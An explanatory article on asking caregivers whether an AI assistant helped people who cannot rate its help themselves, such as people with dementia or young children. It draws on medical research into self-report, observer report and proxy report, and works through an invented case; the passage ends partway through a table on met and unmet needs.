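# Family members and caregivers as judges of whether AI help worked

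## What it means to ask a caregiver whether an AI helped

Reviewers normally ask the recipient, the person an AI assistant was meant to help, whether it helped. In caregiver review, they instead ask a family member, friend or paid carer who looks after the recipient, or a parent if the recipient is a child. This is needed when the recipient cannot judge the advice well or report on it fully. Direct studies of caregivers judging AI are recent and few, but medicine has relied on caregivers' answers about patients for decades. Most of the definitions and measurements that a reviewer of AI help can use come from medicine.

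### Recipients who cannot rate the help they got

Health researchers largely agree on why some people cannot report on themselves. According to *Measuring the reliability of proxy respondents in behavioural assessments*, a 2023 paper, a cognitive or language impairment can stop a person from understanding the question, being aware of their own state, or expressing an answer. People near the end of life may be too sick to reply. The affected groups include very young children and people with dementia, brain injury, chronic mental illness or severe physical illness, though a person in one of these groups may still be able to answer.

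Developers of AI assistants usually judge whether an answer helped by thumbs-up, star ratings, and whether the user came back the next day. But to rate advice well, a person needs to have some idea of whether it was right, remember it until the results are known, and be able to give a rating. Someone who does not know that an answer was wrong may well give it a thumbs-up. A user who has forgotten the answer by evening cannot connect it with an appointment missed two days later. A very ill person may leave no rating, and a missing rating looks the same whether the help was good, bad or never read. Continued use is even weaker evidence, because people may also return when they have forgotten the last bad answer or when nobody else is awake to ask.

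All of these claims are inferences from how self-report fails in health research, not findings from tests of AI ratings in these groups. Healthy adults also rate advice they cannot check, so these groups differ from them only in degree.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a 78-year-old woman with moderate dementia lives alone and uses an AI assistant on her phone. Her daughter visits most evenings. One Monday the mother asks the assistant about three things.

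At four in the afternoon she finds her morning tablet still in the pill box and asks whether to take it. The assistant tells her to take it now and carry on as normal tomorrow, without asking what the tablet is. Then she asks when she is due at the eye clinic, and the assistant reads out Wednesday at half past ten from her phone's calendar. Finally she photographs a letter from the council saying that her housing support is under review. She thinks this means she will lose her flat. The assistant explains that the review is routine and that she should return the enclosed form by the end of the month.

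On Tuesday evening the daughter reads the assistant's three answers to her mother. The pill compartment is empty. The appointment card on the fridge is for Thursday, not Wednesday. The council's form is blank on the kitchen table. Her mother is cheerful and does not remember asking anything. A reviewer now asks the daughter whether the assistant helped.

### Correctness, uptake and experience

The daughter cannot give one sensible answer, because the question has three parts. Correctness is whether the advice was right. Uptake is whether the recipient understood it and acted on it, so that the need was met. Experience is whether the recipient felt helped. Suppose the assistant read the council letter correctly. The mother may well have felt better for the explanation, but the form is still blank, so uptake failed. A yes or no from the daughter would not show which parts succeeded and which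 failed.

Her position is different for each part. She has no special access to whether the answers were correct. Whether a late tablet is safe depends on the medicine, and she can't learn that from having known her mother for fifty years. She does have practical advantages over her mother, because she can read the leaflet, ring the pharmacist, or look at the card on the fridge, which is how she caught the wrong day. But anyone who looks at the card can see when the appointment is. With the tablet, she is a layperson judging medical advice, and a confident answer may persuade her as easily as it persuaded her mother.

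Caregivers can help most in judging uptake, meaning whether the person acted on the AI's help. A daughter can see that a form is still blank, and she will know on Thursday whether her mother got to the clinic. Even on uptake, she sees results more often than causes. An empty pillbox compartment could mean that her mother took the tablet at four o'clock, took it at nine that evening, or dropped it behind the sofa.

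The daughter can describe what her mother did and how she looked, but she has to infer how her mother felt. If her mother was in good spirits on Tuesday, the explanation may have reassured her, or she may have forgotten the letter.

### Self-report, observer report and proxy report

Drug regulators care most about the distinction between describing and inferring, because a caregiver's answer in a trial can become evidence that a medicine works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both separate three kinds of report.

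A self-report is the recipient's own answer. FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), guidance for companies that run trials, still counts an answer as a self-report when a helper reads the questions aloud or marks the form for someone who cannot hold a pen, provided that the helper adds no interpretation. FDA warns that a helper's presence may still affect the answers and wants a standard procedure for how helpers assist. If a daughter reads out a question and taps the answer her mother gives, that answer is a self-report, but it stops being one if she explains what her mother means.

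An observer report describes signs, events or behaviour that someone other than the patient or a health professional saw in daily life. It doesn't involve medical judgement or guesses about inner states. FDA defines a proxy report as one in which someone else reports on the patient's experience as if they were the patient. It discourages any use of proxy reports and recommends observer reports when patients cannot answer. Its standard example is itching, where a caregiver can count how often the patient scratches even though only the patient knows how bad the itch is.

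| Kind of report | Who answers | A question about itching | A question about the council letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The recipient, with practical help if needed | How bad is the itch? | Did the explanation put your mind at rest? |
| Observer report | The caregiver | How often did you see scratching today? | How often did you see her go back to the letter? |
| Proxy report | The caregiver | How bad was the itch? | How reassured did she feel? |

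Moving from one row to another changes what the reviewer measures as well as who answers. The FDA makes this explicit for pain. Adolescents who can report for themselves can rate its intensity, but for children aged two and under, it may be necessary to measure pain behaviour instead. Similarly, counting how often the mother went back to the letter provides evidence about reassurance but doesn't measure it.

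The FDA definition requires a proxy to answer *as if* they were the patient, but the agency's own examples of proxy questions include "Please rate your child's tiredness over the past 24 hours", which does not ask the parent to answer as the child. In practice, the FDA distinguishes between what a caregiver can see and what a caregiver has to infer.

EMA's *Appendix 2 to the guideline on the evaluation of anticancer medicinal products* (2016) defines a proxy in nearly the same way but has a less strict rule on using one. EMA wants trials to avoid proxies in general, but accepts them where the patient clearly cannot contribute (very young children, people with cognitive impairment, the severely ill) and where the information would otherwise be lost. The protocol must then specify when a proxy's answer may replace the patient's. The document is not quite consistent about observers. The main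 text restricts them to reporting events and behaviour they can see, while the glossary reproduces an older FDA passage that lets them add an opinion.

The European position has since become less clear. The 2016 glossary states that a proxy report is not a patient-reported outcome, the regulators' term for a self-report. EMA's *Reflection paper on patient experience data* (2025), a draft for consultation, lists proxy reports among the normal ways of collecting patient-reported outcomes. ACRO (2026), a trade association of clinical research companies, responded by asking the agency to clarify how observer and proxy reports differ.

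Other sources use the word "proxy" even more loosely than regulators do. *Development of consensus-based considerations for use of adult proxy reporting* (Lapin, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a task force of the International Society for Quality of Life Research (ISOQOL) reviewed 39 sources, including questionnaires and guidance documents, and that only the regulators' documents defined the term consistently. Eight of the 39 never mentioned proxies. One set of research standards used "proxy" interchangeably with "caregiver", another body used it interchangeably with "observer", and some sources counted doctors and nurses as proxies. Only 12 gave any guidance on whose viewpoint the proxy should take.

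That last gap matters because a proxy can answer from two viewpoints. Dagne, Doherty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Informal carers’ perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* that regulators often recognise only the proxy who answers as the patient would, while researchers also recognise the proxy who gives their own view of the patient. "How reassured do you think your mother was?" is an own-view question, while "How reassured would your mother say she was?" is an as-the-person question. The wider meaning is more useful for reviewing AI help: a proxy is anyone who answers a question about the recipient in the recipient's place, from either viewpoint.

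Lapin and colleagues object to FDA's position that caregivers should report only what they can see. They argue that this would have serious consequences for people who cannot self-report, since nobody would assess their quality of life, and that it would imply discarding well-developed dementia questionnaires that ask caregivers about subjective matters. The objection also applies to AI. A review confined to visible events would catch the blank form but miss a mother who spent the night frightened by a badly worded answer, unless her fright showed. FDA's warning still applies, though, and a caregiver's guess about feelings should not be recorded as if the recipient had given it.

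Correctness does not fit any of the three kinds. When the daughter says that the tablet advice was right, she is making a medical judgement rather than reporting her mother's experience or anything she saw. Regulators would take that judgement from a trained professional.

### Agreement, accuracy, bias and random error

Most research on proxies measures agreement, meaning how closely their answers match the patient's. Agreement is easy to mistake for accuracy, which is how closely an answer matches the facts. Suppose a mother and daughter both say that an AI's reminder about a Wednesday appointment was useful, but the appointment is on Thursday. They agree, and both are wrong. If the mother then says that nobody explained a letter to her, but the daughter has the explanation on her phone, the daughter is right even though they disagree.

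Checking accuracy requires a source other than the caregiver or the recipient. *The use of proxy respondents in studies of older adults*, a 2000 review, found support for proxy ratings in many but not all areas when older people could not answer for themselves. It also called for more comparison of proxy answers with medical records, insurance claims and tests of what people can do. For AI advice, the equivalent sources are the pharmacist, the appointment card and the returned form. No outside source can check the recipient's experience, and the closest substitute is the recipient's own account.

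The recipients for whom a reviewer most needs a proxy often cannot answer for themselves. Dagne and colleagues make this point about advanced dementia and conclude that agreement with the recipient is a problematic main test of a proxy's quality. Because measuring agreement requires answers from both, any published figure comes from recipients who could still answer, and applying it to those who cannot is an extrapolation. *Carers’ interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking*, a 2026 study of dementia carers, adds that proxy and patient may understand the same question differently, and that agreement alone is unlikely to show that a questionnaire works.

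Caregivers' ratings can differ from recipients' ratings through bias, which is a consistent lean in one direction, or through random error. If four recipients rate an assistant's help at 7, 5, 8 and 4 out of 10, and their caregivers rate it at 5, 3, 6 and 2, every caregiver is two points lower, which shows bias. If the caregivers instead answer 9, 3, 7 and 5, the differences are +2, −2, −1 and +1. These average out to zero, so there is no bias, but individual answers still have random error of up to two points.

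Averaging many caregivers' answers reduces random error but not bias. If the errors are independent, the average of a hundred caregivers' answers has a tenth of the scatter of a single answer. But if a thousand caregivers all lean two points low, their average will be very precise and still two points low. A reviewer with only one daughter's answer and one mother's has nothing to average, and can't tell from that pair which kind of error is present.

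Health and survey research suggests where bias in caregivers' answers comes from. *Unraveling honest responding*, a 2026 review of survey methods, describes proxies whose own beliefs influence their answers without their noticing, and others who describe someone they know too favourably. A parent's answer about a small child may measure the parent's concern, which *Measuring health-related quality of life in infants and toddlers* gives as a reason for the advice to report behaviour that adults can see. By analogy, a daughter might rate a chatbot's help too low because she distrusts chatbots, or too high because she is relieved that something else is answering her parent's questions, though this is a guess. A bias between caregiver and recipient shows only that their answers differ consistently, not which of them is wrong.

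### The order of decisions

A reviewer considering asking the daughter has several decisions to make, and their order matters because an early one can make later ones unnecessary. If the mother can say for herself whether the explanation of the letter reassured her, the reviewer doesn't need to work out how the daughter should guess.

1. Can the recipient answer, with practical help if necessary?
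2. Of the questions that remain, which can a caregiver answer from what they have seen, which call for inference, and which should go to a professional or a record?
3. Where the caregiver has to infer, should the question ask for the caregiver's own view or for the answer the recipient would give?
4. Which caregiver is in a position to know?
5. Can that caregiver recognise wrong advice?
6. If the product lets caregivers review conversations, how much should this one see?
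7. How closely do the caregiver's answers match the recipient's, where both exist, and do they lean one way?
8. What happens when the two disagree?
9. How much weight can the caregiver's verdict bear in the end, and for which of the three parts?

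## Deciding whether the person can answer for themselves

A reviewer should try self-report first and turn to a proxy only if it fails. Lapin and colleagues note that dementia alone does not make someone's answers unreliable, and that it takes different forms. The dementia that 30 to 40 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease develop, for example, often harms planning more than memory. Lapin and colleagues leave open whether researchers should have to show that a person cannot answer before bringing in a proxy. Kinchin (2025), in *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline*, objects that health economists commonly switch to proxies as soon as a doctor diagnoses a condition such as Lewy body dementia.

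### What people with dementia can report

Most of the evidence concerns quality of life rather than advice. Beer, Flicker and colleagues (2010), in *Factors Associated with Self and Informant Ratings of the Quality of Life*, studied 351 people with dementia in care homes. They found that 226 of them, or 64 per cent, could rate their own quality of life on a standard questionnaire, while the rest could not. Those who could had a median score of 17 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of cognition on which lower scores mean greater impairment, so many were past the mild stage. People who had fallen, were in pain or had been restrained by staff gave lower ratings, a pattern that random answers would not show.

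*Carers' recognition of concurrent visual impairment in dementia* (2025) found that people with mild to moderate dementia and their carers described the person's visual problems similarly. The researchers took this as a sign that the self-reports were accurate. This agreement is weaker evidence than the link with falls and pain, because the person and the carer could both be wrong.

In *Exploring older people's understanding of the QOL-ACC*, Lay, Crocker and colleagues (2024) studied how answers go wrong by asking 44 residents of Australian care homes to think aloud while filling in a six-question form. Three coders sorted each problem by the stage where it arose: understanding the question, recalling the facts, judging them, or matching the judgement to one of the five options. A separate category, "struggle", covered people who needed the interviewer's help to answer.

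The 20 residents with cognitive impairment had 32 problems with the form in total, including all eight cases of struggling to answer, but the 24 residents without impairment also had 18. When asked how often their pain was well managed, several people instead reported how much pain they had. Others ignored the instruction to answer about today and averaged over a longer period. So if a recipient with dementia gives an odd answer, the problem may be with the question.

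### Cut-off scores

Some questionnaires come with an MMSE score below which self-report is unlikely to work. Lapin and colleagues give these limits for two dementia questionnaires, the QOL-AD and the DEMQOL. The DEMQOL's developers advise against self-report in severe dementia because people leave too many answers blank. Lay and colleagues propose a limit for their own questionnaire, the QOL-ACC, and cite a related study for the EQ-5D-5L, a general health questionnaire.

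| Questionnaire | Made for | MMSE range in which people can answer for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| QOL-AD | People with Alzheimer's disease | Above 10 |
| DEMQOL | People with dementia | 10 and above |
| QOL-ACC | Older people in aged care | 18 and above, or 20 and above |
| EQ-5D-5L | Any adult | 23 and above |

The limit ranges from 10 to 23 depending on the questionnaire, so it is not a property of the person. The two lowest limits are for questionnaires that an interviewer can administer, often with simpler wording or pictures. The QOL-ACC residents filled in their forms themselves, and Lay and colleagues think an interviewer could help more people with lower scores to answer.

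The paper's own limit is also uncertain. The researchers graded residents red, meaning unable to self-report reliably, if they struggled and had more than one other problem. Only four people got that grade, all with scores below 20. Nobody in the sample scored 19, and the paper gives the limit as 18 in one place and 20 in another. Of the six people with moderate impairment, one was graded green, meaning they didn't struggle and had at most one problem. A strict cut-off at the top of the moderate range would have kept that person from self-reporting.

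None of these limits comes from questions about AI advice. A reviewer who already knows a recipient's MMSE score can use it to predict difficulty answering. Kinchin suggests using cognitive tests this way, to decide how to ask rather than whom to exclude.

### The argument for keeping self-report, and the objections

Kinchin mainly argues that switching to proxies early distorts decisions. In 2024 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, turned down the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab. NICE acknowledged that proxy ratings might have understated patients' quality of life. Self-reports might not have changed the decision, but the case shows that a proxy's bias can enter into decisions about other people's treatment. The gap between proxy and patient ratings also tends to widen as dementia gets worse.

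A serious objection to self-report is that people with moderate to severe dementia often give different answers when they complete the EQ-5D-5L twice. Kinchin cites intraclass correlations of less than 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. In Lewy body dementia, attention can change dramatically within hours. Kinchin proposes asking more often, in short sessions, at the person's best time of day. Some of the inconsistency may also be real change, since someone who is content in the morning and frightened at dusk can truthfully give different answers.

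Another objection is that some people with dementia don't recognise their own difficulties. Researchers on the British IDEAL programme discuss both sides in *Does awareness of condition help people with mild-to-moderate dementia to live well?* (2021). People who play down their symptoms may also want to present their lives as unchanged, but quality of life is subjective, and a person who feels content isn't mistaken about it. Some people in the IDEAL data with low awareness reported a worse life than some with high awareness, so the data don't suggest that low awareness simply produces cheerful answers.

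Kinchin's case is weakest on technology. Kinchin cites the ARMADA study as a sign that computerised tools could let people report for themselves for longer, but ARMADA examined computerised tests of cognition, and taking such a test is a different task from saying how one feels. Kinchin also concedes that adapted methods need money, training and validation that health systems may not provide.

For AI help, the subjective argument applies mainly to experience. A woman who doesn't know she has dementia can still say whether an explanation calmed her, but she can't reliably say whether she posted the form.

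### Children

Age is as rough a guide as diagnosis to whether someone can answer for themselves, though the lower age limit is firmer. In *Enhancing validity, reliability and participation in self-reported health outcome measurement for children*, Coombes, Bristowe and colleagues (2021) reviewed 81 studies covering almost 34,000 children and concluded that those under five cannot reliably report on their health. Children up to seven need two response options because they think in either-or terms, and from about eight they can use three. Rows of drawn faces work better than worded scales or a line on which the child makes a mark.

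Several of the studies show why young children's answers can be unreliable. Three-year-olds tended to say yes even when they knew the answer was no, a habit mostly gone by five or six. Among 100 children aged four to seven with cancer, only 40 per cent understood "yesterday", so the researchers asked about today instead. Children also reported more pain on scales that began with a smiling face than on those that began with a neutral one, apparently because they mixed up pain with mood. If a smiling face stands for "the AI helped", children could easily report their mood instead.

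The evidence conflicts on whether children between five and eight can answer for themselves. In *How young can children reliably and validly self-report*, Varni, Limbers and Burwinkle (2007) used answers from 8,591 children to test whether self-report works from age five. American studies with their questionnaire, the PedsQL, have supported self-report from that age, but studies in other countries have found that young children answer related questions inconsistently. *The validity and reliability of the interviewer-administered EQ-5D-Y-3L version in young children* (2023) gives eight as the recommended age for completing another common questionnaire alone.

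Hartman, Emons and Oort (2026), in *Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment*, offer the explanation that Varni's team told parents to help, while many of the other studies used interviewers with no parent involved. They also describe a five-year-old who said that she had trouble walking but not running. She was supposed to answer about the past month, but she answered about that morning, when she had tripped in the schoolyard.

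### The FACIT sequence

FACIT, an organisation that publishes questionnaires for people with chronic illness, recommends trying four ways of getting an answer, in order. Lapin and colleagues list them:

1. **Self-report.** The recipient answers alone. Larger print or a recorded voice may be all that this takes.
2. **Self-report with a neutral helper.** Someone with no personal stake reads out the question or marks the form. This suits a person who understands the question but can't read it or press the button.
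3. **Self-report with a familiar helper.** A friend or relative takes over, perhaps because the recipient is anxious with strangers or has speech that only the family can follow.
4. **Proxy report.** Someone else supplies the answer.

In the first three steps, the answers still come from the recipient. Aneurin Bevan University Health Board's *What if I am unable to answer the questions myself*, a page for patients in Wales, says the answers must be "your own, and not those of the person helping you". The steps put a neutral helper before a familiar one because a relative usually has an opinion about the answer.

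The FDA is stricter about children. If a child can self-report, it wants the child to answer without help from parents, investigators or anyone else. It suggests touch screens, games and automated reading of the questions to make this easier. If answering alone doesn't suit a younger child, it suggests a trained interviewer or an observer report.

### How a helper changes the answer

Hartman and colleagues' study shows how large the effect of a familiar helper might be. They compared 197 Dutch children aged five to seven who answered the PedsQL at home, with a parent reading the questions aloud, and 106 who answered at school with a trained student. Parents and students were both told to read the question, write down the answer and add nothing.

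Children with a parent present rated their social, school and physical lives 0.7 to 1 standard deviation higher, a large difference, but their emotional ratings barely changed. Parents also rated the child, and the correlation between the child's and the parent's answers was close to zero or negative at school but between 0.31 and 0.55 at home. The parents' ratings were much the same in both groups, so the difference came from the children's answers.

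Hartman and colleagues think parents probably clarified words and jogged memories, which brought out the child's own view more clearly. But the figures would look the same if children had picked up their parents' opinions. The procedure made that easy, since parents at home were told to fill in their own form first and would have had their answers fresh in mind. The schools also helped choose which classes answered where, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even with a parent present, the children's answers to related questions were still less consistent than researchers normally accept.

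A relative's presence can also make people hold back. In an American telephone survey that Coombes and colleagues include, adolescents reported less smoking when a parent was present. Similarly, a mother with dementia may not want her daughter to hear that she couldn't follow the assistant's answer, or that she asked it about money.

Hartman and colleagues conclude that parents should get brief instructions on how to rephrase a question neutrally, explain the period it covers and prompt memory without leading, and that researchers should record what help parents gave. This approach would suit the third FACIT step well, but there is still a problem when the helper also has to give an opinion. A daughter may steer her mother by answering first, but if she waits, she will have already heard her mother's answer. If two people are available, one should help and the other should answer as the caregiver.

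### When self-report is impossible

FDA's preference for observer reports over proxy reports applies here. Its October 2025 guidance also indicates that an observer report is worth having when the observed behaviour gives information about the symptom. In its worked example, young children can't say how often they have a symptom, so the company runs a pilot study to check for this link before counting behaviour that a parent can see.

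Nobody has done this groundwork for most of what an AI assistant might make someone feel. A woman who keeps going back to a letter may be worried about it, or she may have forgotten that she read it. Lapin and colleagues object that a rule of reporting only what is visible leaves inner states unmeasured. Their objection is therefore stronger for AI help than for itching, where the behaviour is at least closely tied to the feeling. It seems reasonable to collect the observer report first and to label any proxy's estimate of the feeling separately.

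A reviewer of many recipients can also borrow FDA's arrangement for a trial that covers children of all ages. Caregivers report scratching for every child, and children who are able to also rate their own itch. This gives the reviewer one measure that is comparable across everyone and keeps the answers of those who can speak for themselves. The two measures should stay separate. The DEMQOL's developers, for instance, warn against using the proxy's answers to fill in those a patient left blank.

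### Asking the recipient about AI help

The procedure below adapts these methods from health questionnaires and has not itself been tested in a trial. AI help is harder to ask about than quality of life, because a quality-of-life question is mostly about how someone feels now, while a question about an AI's answer is about a particular event, which a person with memory loss may not remember. However, an assistant on a phone can ask the recipient seconds after the event, which a clinic can rarely do.

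1. **Ask straight after the conversation**, with the AI's answer or the user's photograph still on the screen. This takes most of the load off memory.
2. **Ask one concrete question.** "Was the assistant helpful today?" makes the recipient remember several answers and average them. "Does this letter worry you?" doesn't.
3. **Offer yes and no, or two pictures.** Kinchin recommends pictures beside the points on a scale, and Talking Mats, a set of picture symbols for people who have trouble with words. People who manage two options easily can have three.
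4. **Include a question with a known answer.** If the recipient says yes to having asked about a train, when the conversation was about a letter, the other yeses mean little.
5. **Repeat the question about fifteen minutes later, the other way round.** "Does this letter worry you?" becomes "Do you feel all right about this letter?" Someone who says yes to both may be agreeing with whatever the screen shows. Coombes and colleagues include a study that retested children on a pain scale after fifteen minutes and found a correlation of 0.77, so even good answers won't match perfectly. A repeat on the next day would mainly test whether the person remembers the conversation.
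6. **Judge over several conversations.** Lay and colleagues needed six questions to grade each resident, and the struggles came mostly on the first two, even though everyone had practised. One muddled answer on a bad afternoon is not enough to write someone off.

If the answers still conflict, the reviewer can try another time of day, then a neutral helper, then a familiar one. A proxy should answer only the questions that the person can't answer consistently at any of these steps, because someone who can't say what the assistant told her to do may still be able to say that it frightened her.

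Consistent answers are not always true, particularly about uptake. In one study in the Coombes review, researchers compared what 104 children and adolescents with asthma said about their inhaler use with readings from an electronic counter on the device. More than half overstated their use by over 25 per cent, though all were eight or older, well within the age for self-report. A reviewer should check any record that exists, even if the recipient can answer well.

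### The mother's answers on Monday and Tuesday

In the invented case, the reviewer went to the daughter on Tuesday evening without asking the mother anything. Suppose the mother had answered questions on her phone on Monday instead. As soon as the assistant finishes explaining the council's letter, the screen shows her photograph of it with a question about whether it worries her, and she presses no. Fifteen minutes later, a second question appears about whether she feels all right about the letter, and she presses yes. She also answers correctly that she didn't ask about a train. Her answers are a usable self-report of her experience, so her daughter doesn't need to guess at it.

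She then gets a question on the phone about whether she has to send anything back to the council, and she presses no. She is calm but has missed the point of the explanation, and the reviewer knows this while there is still time to return the form. Asking whether she took her tablet would be less useful, because she might well say yes, and the inhaler study is a reason not to take her word for it. Asking her whether the advice about the tablet was right would be no use.

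By Tuesday evening she doesn't remember the conversation. If the reviewer asks her now whether the explanation reassured her, a blank look will mean that the question came too late, not that she can't report her feelings. The reviewer can still show her the letter and ask whether it worries her. Her answer will be a real self-report, but only of how she feels on Tuesday. The reviewer's only remaining source for how she felt on Monday afternoon is the daughter, who was not in the flat at the time.

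## Choosing questions a caregiver can answer

The daughter can report what she found on Tuesday evening, but not how her mother took the explanation of the council's letter on Monday. Health researchers have a rule of thumb that caregivers do well on things they can see, such as walking, and badly on inner states, such as pain or worry. The rule works fairly well for children, but for adults with dementia it works best for walking and is unreliable for much else.

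### Parents and children

*Are We Agreed?* (Khanna, Khadka and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies in which children aged 5 to 18 and their proxies, nearly always parents, answered the same questions about the child's health. The studies covered 3,084 children and 3,300 proxies. Nine had figures for overall quality of life that could be pooled, giving an intraclass correlation of 0.49 between children's and proxies' answers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.61). Values below 0.5 usually count as poor agreement.

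The reviewers pooled kappa for separate areas of health. Kappa measures how much two people's answers match beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.78 for vision, 0.65 for using the hands and 0.64 for walking, but 0.36 to 0.38 for pain and 0.25 to 0.27 for emotion. In 29 of the 30 studies, proxies gave their own view of the child instead of guessing what the child would say.

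Speech is an exception to the rule, with a kappa of only 0.30 even though anyone can hear a child talk. The questionnaire asks how well other people understand the child, and a parent who has learned to follow unclear speech may not notice how much strangers miss.

Individual studies also vary a great deal. Among 654 Japanese pairs from the general population, kappa was 0.91 for self-care and 0.12 for feeling worried, sad or unhappy, as the rule predicts. But for mothers of about 60 South African children with disabilities, kappa was no higher for walking (0.15) than for sadness (0.21). For mothers of other children in the same study, kappa for walking was 0.60.

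*Quality of Life (QoL) of Children and Adolescents* (Hetherington, Wakefield and colleagues, 2022), a small Australian study, compared the answers of 18 patients aged 12 to 17 who had high-risk cancer with those of their mothers. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.94 for mobility (interval 0.81 to 1.00) and 0.00 for pain (interval −0.56 to 0.56). The intervals don't overlap, so the mothers probably did judge mobility better than pain, but 18 pairs are too few to show how badly they judged pain. Most of the young people who filled in the form chose "some" pain and none chose "a lot", and when answers vary so little, a few mismatches can bring kappa down to zero.

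How well a caregiver can answer a question also depends on whether they are there to see what it covers. Budha and Ghimire (2026), in *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS*, interviewed 105 children in Kathmandu and a parent of each. Agreement between child and parent (ICC) was 0.61 for physical functioning and 0.52 for emotions, but only 0.19 for social life and 0.17 for school. A parent at home can't see whether a child keeps up with peers, as friends and teachers can. Of the children, 21 per cent said they sometimes had trouble keeping up, compared with 7 per cent of parents who said so. Parents tend to know when a child misses school for a hospital appointment, and on that question 92 per cent of children and 97 per cent of parents answered "sometimes". People often use an AI assistant when they are alone, so caregivers don't see many of its effects either.

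Parent and child can also answer together. In a Canadian asthma study that Khanna and colleagues include, parents who answered alone barely agreed with their children (ICCs of 0.02 and 0.17 on two questionnaires). With joint answers, the ICCs rose to 0.55 and 0.74. Some of that increase is automatic, because the child helped produce the joint answer. A reviewer who uses joint answers should record them as joint, since nobody can tell afterwards whose view they reflect.

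### Adults with dementia

Buchholz, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between self- and proxy-rated quality of life*, studied 174 people with dementia living at home in Germany. Nurses interviewed each person and a family caregiver separately, using the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that covers five areas of health with five possible answers for each, from no problems to extreme problems. The caregivers gave their own view of the person's health.

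Of the 870 pairs of answers, 44.2 per cent were identical. The caregiver reported more problems than the recipient in 38.0 per cent and fewer in 17.8 per cent. Only nine pairs of people matched in all five areas.

*Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations* (Hussain, Keetharuth and colleagues, 2025) used the same questionnaire in a reanalysis of older dementia studies. The table lists its figures for relatives alongside the German figures and the pooled figures for children, which come from different questionnaires.

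| Area | Children: Khanna and colleagues | Dementia: Buchholz and colleagues | Dementia: Hussain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility or walking | 0.61 to 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Self-care | no pooled figure | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Usual activities | not in the questionnaires | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Pain | 0.36 to 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Anxiety or low mood | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

In both dementia studies, caregivers and the people they cared for agreed least about usual activities, even less than about anxiety, although a caregiver can watch someone cook or shop. They agreed about pain at least as much as about self-care. Buchholz and colleagues suggest that people may be embarrassed to admit they need help with washing, and that caregivers who do a task themselves may underrate what the person could do alone. They also point out that few people chose the worst options for pain or anxiety,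 which left less room to disagree.

"Usual activities" is also a vague phrase. In the care homes that Hussain and colleagues studied, about 77 per cent of residents' answers and 63 per cent of staff answers reported no problems with usual activities, but nearly half of relatives' answers gave the worst rating. These are not matched pairs, so some of the gap may come from who answered. Relatives may also have been thinking of the person's old life, and residents and staff of a day in the home. If so, each group could have answered correctly for what they took the question to mean.

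Other questionnaires give similarly uneven results. In *Impact of neurocognitive deficits on patient–proxy agreement regarding health-related quality of life*, a study of adults with a slow-growing brain tumour, patient and proxy gave identical scores for hair loss in 77 per cent of cases and for mental health in 9 per cent. This difference supports the rule less strongly than it appears to, because hair loss is a single question and the mental health score adds up several, which makes an exact match much harder. In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, which covered 1,330 people with dementia, agreement was best on the marriage item, where kappa was only 0.26.

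### Overestimates, underestimates and the middle option

Caregivers of people with dementia tend to report more problems than the recipients do, but the German figures show errors in both directions. Caregivers tended to report more problems when recipients reported few, and fewer when recipients reported serious ones. Part of this pattern would appear even if caregivers had no bias. If a recipient chooses "no problems", the caregiver can only give the same rating or a worse one, and random error alone would make the caregiver's answer less extreme on average.

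Buchholz and colleagues also found that caregivers chose the middle option, "moderate problems", more often than recipients did, 245 times against 141 across the five areas. The researchers suspect that caregivers choose the middle option when they are unsure. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because caregivers also chose the two worst options more often, 162 times against 124. The largest drop from recipients' answers to caregivers' was in "no problems", from 359 to 243.

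A reviewer can reduce guessing by offering "don't know" as an answer. Without that option, a daughter who has no idea whether an explanation reassured her mother may tick "somewhat", and the reviewer will record it as a lukewarm rating of the assistant.

Caregivers may be right even when their agreement with recipients is low. Hussain and colleagues found that caregivers' answers followed a decline in daily functioning more closely than recipients' did, and that recipients often reported an improvement in usual activities while their functioning was getting worse. If caregivers also filled in the scales of functioning, as they often do in dementia research, some of that match comes from the same person answering both. Still, the finding is a reason not to dismiss a caregiver's account of what someone can do merely because the recipient disputes it.

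A question for a caregiver should be about something they were present for or something that leaves a trace, and it should mean the same to everyone. "Is the council's form filled in?" meets both conditions. "Is your mother managing her post?" is about visible behaviour, but "managing", like "usual activities", can mean different things to different people.

### Asking whether a need was met

Quality-of-life questions ask how someone is. Reviewers of AI help also need to know whether a particular problem got the help it called for, which is closer to what researchers measure as met and unmet needs. The best-known instrument for older people is the Camberwell Assessment of Need for the Elderly (CANE), an interview covering 24 areas, from food and medicines to company and information. For each area the interviewer records one of four ratings:

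- **No need:** there is no problem in this area.
- **Met need:** there is a problem, and the person is getting suitable help with it.
- **Unmet need:** there is a problem, and the person is getting no help or the wrong help.
- **Unknown.**

The CANE has separate columns for the person, the caregiver, staff and the professional doing the assessment. Miranda-Castillo, Woods and Orrell (2013), in *The needs of people with dementia living at home*, used it with 152 people in England. Twenty-seven of them, whose average MMSE score was 5.4, couldn't understand the questions, so the study would have left them out without proxies.

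People with dementia reported an average of 6.6 needs, with 1.2 unmet. Caregivers reported 10.1, with 2.1 unmet, and professionals reported 10.0, with 2.6 unmet. The professionals can't settle who was right, because they based their ratings partly on interviews with both groups. Their ratings were very close to the caregivers', and Miranda-Castillo and colleagues think they may have given the caregivers' views more weight.

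How much recipients and caregivers differ depends heavily on the kind of need. The table gives the percentage of recipients and of caregivers who reported each kind, among the 108 pairs in which both answered.

| Area | Met: recipients | Met: caregivers | Unmet: recipients | Unmet: caregivers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 9 | 22 | 12 | 11 | 0.48 |
| Medicines | 48 | 73 | 2 | 5 | 0.44 |
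| Daytime activities | 19 | 32 | 13 | 43 | 0.24 |
| Company | 7 | 15 | 10 | 32 | 0.42 |
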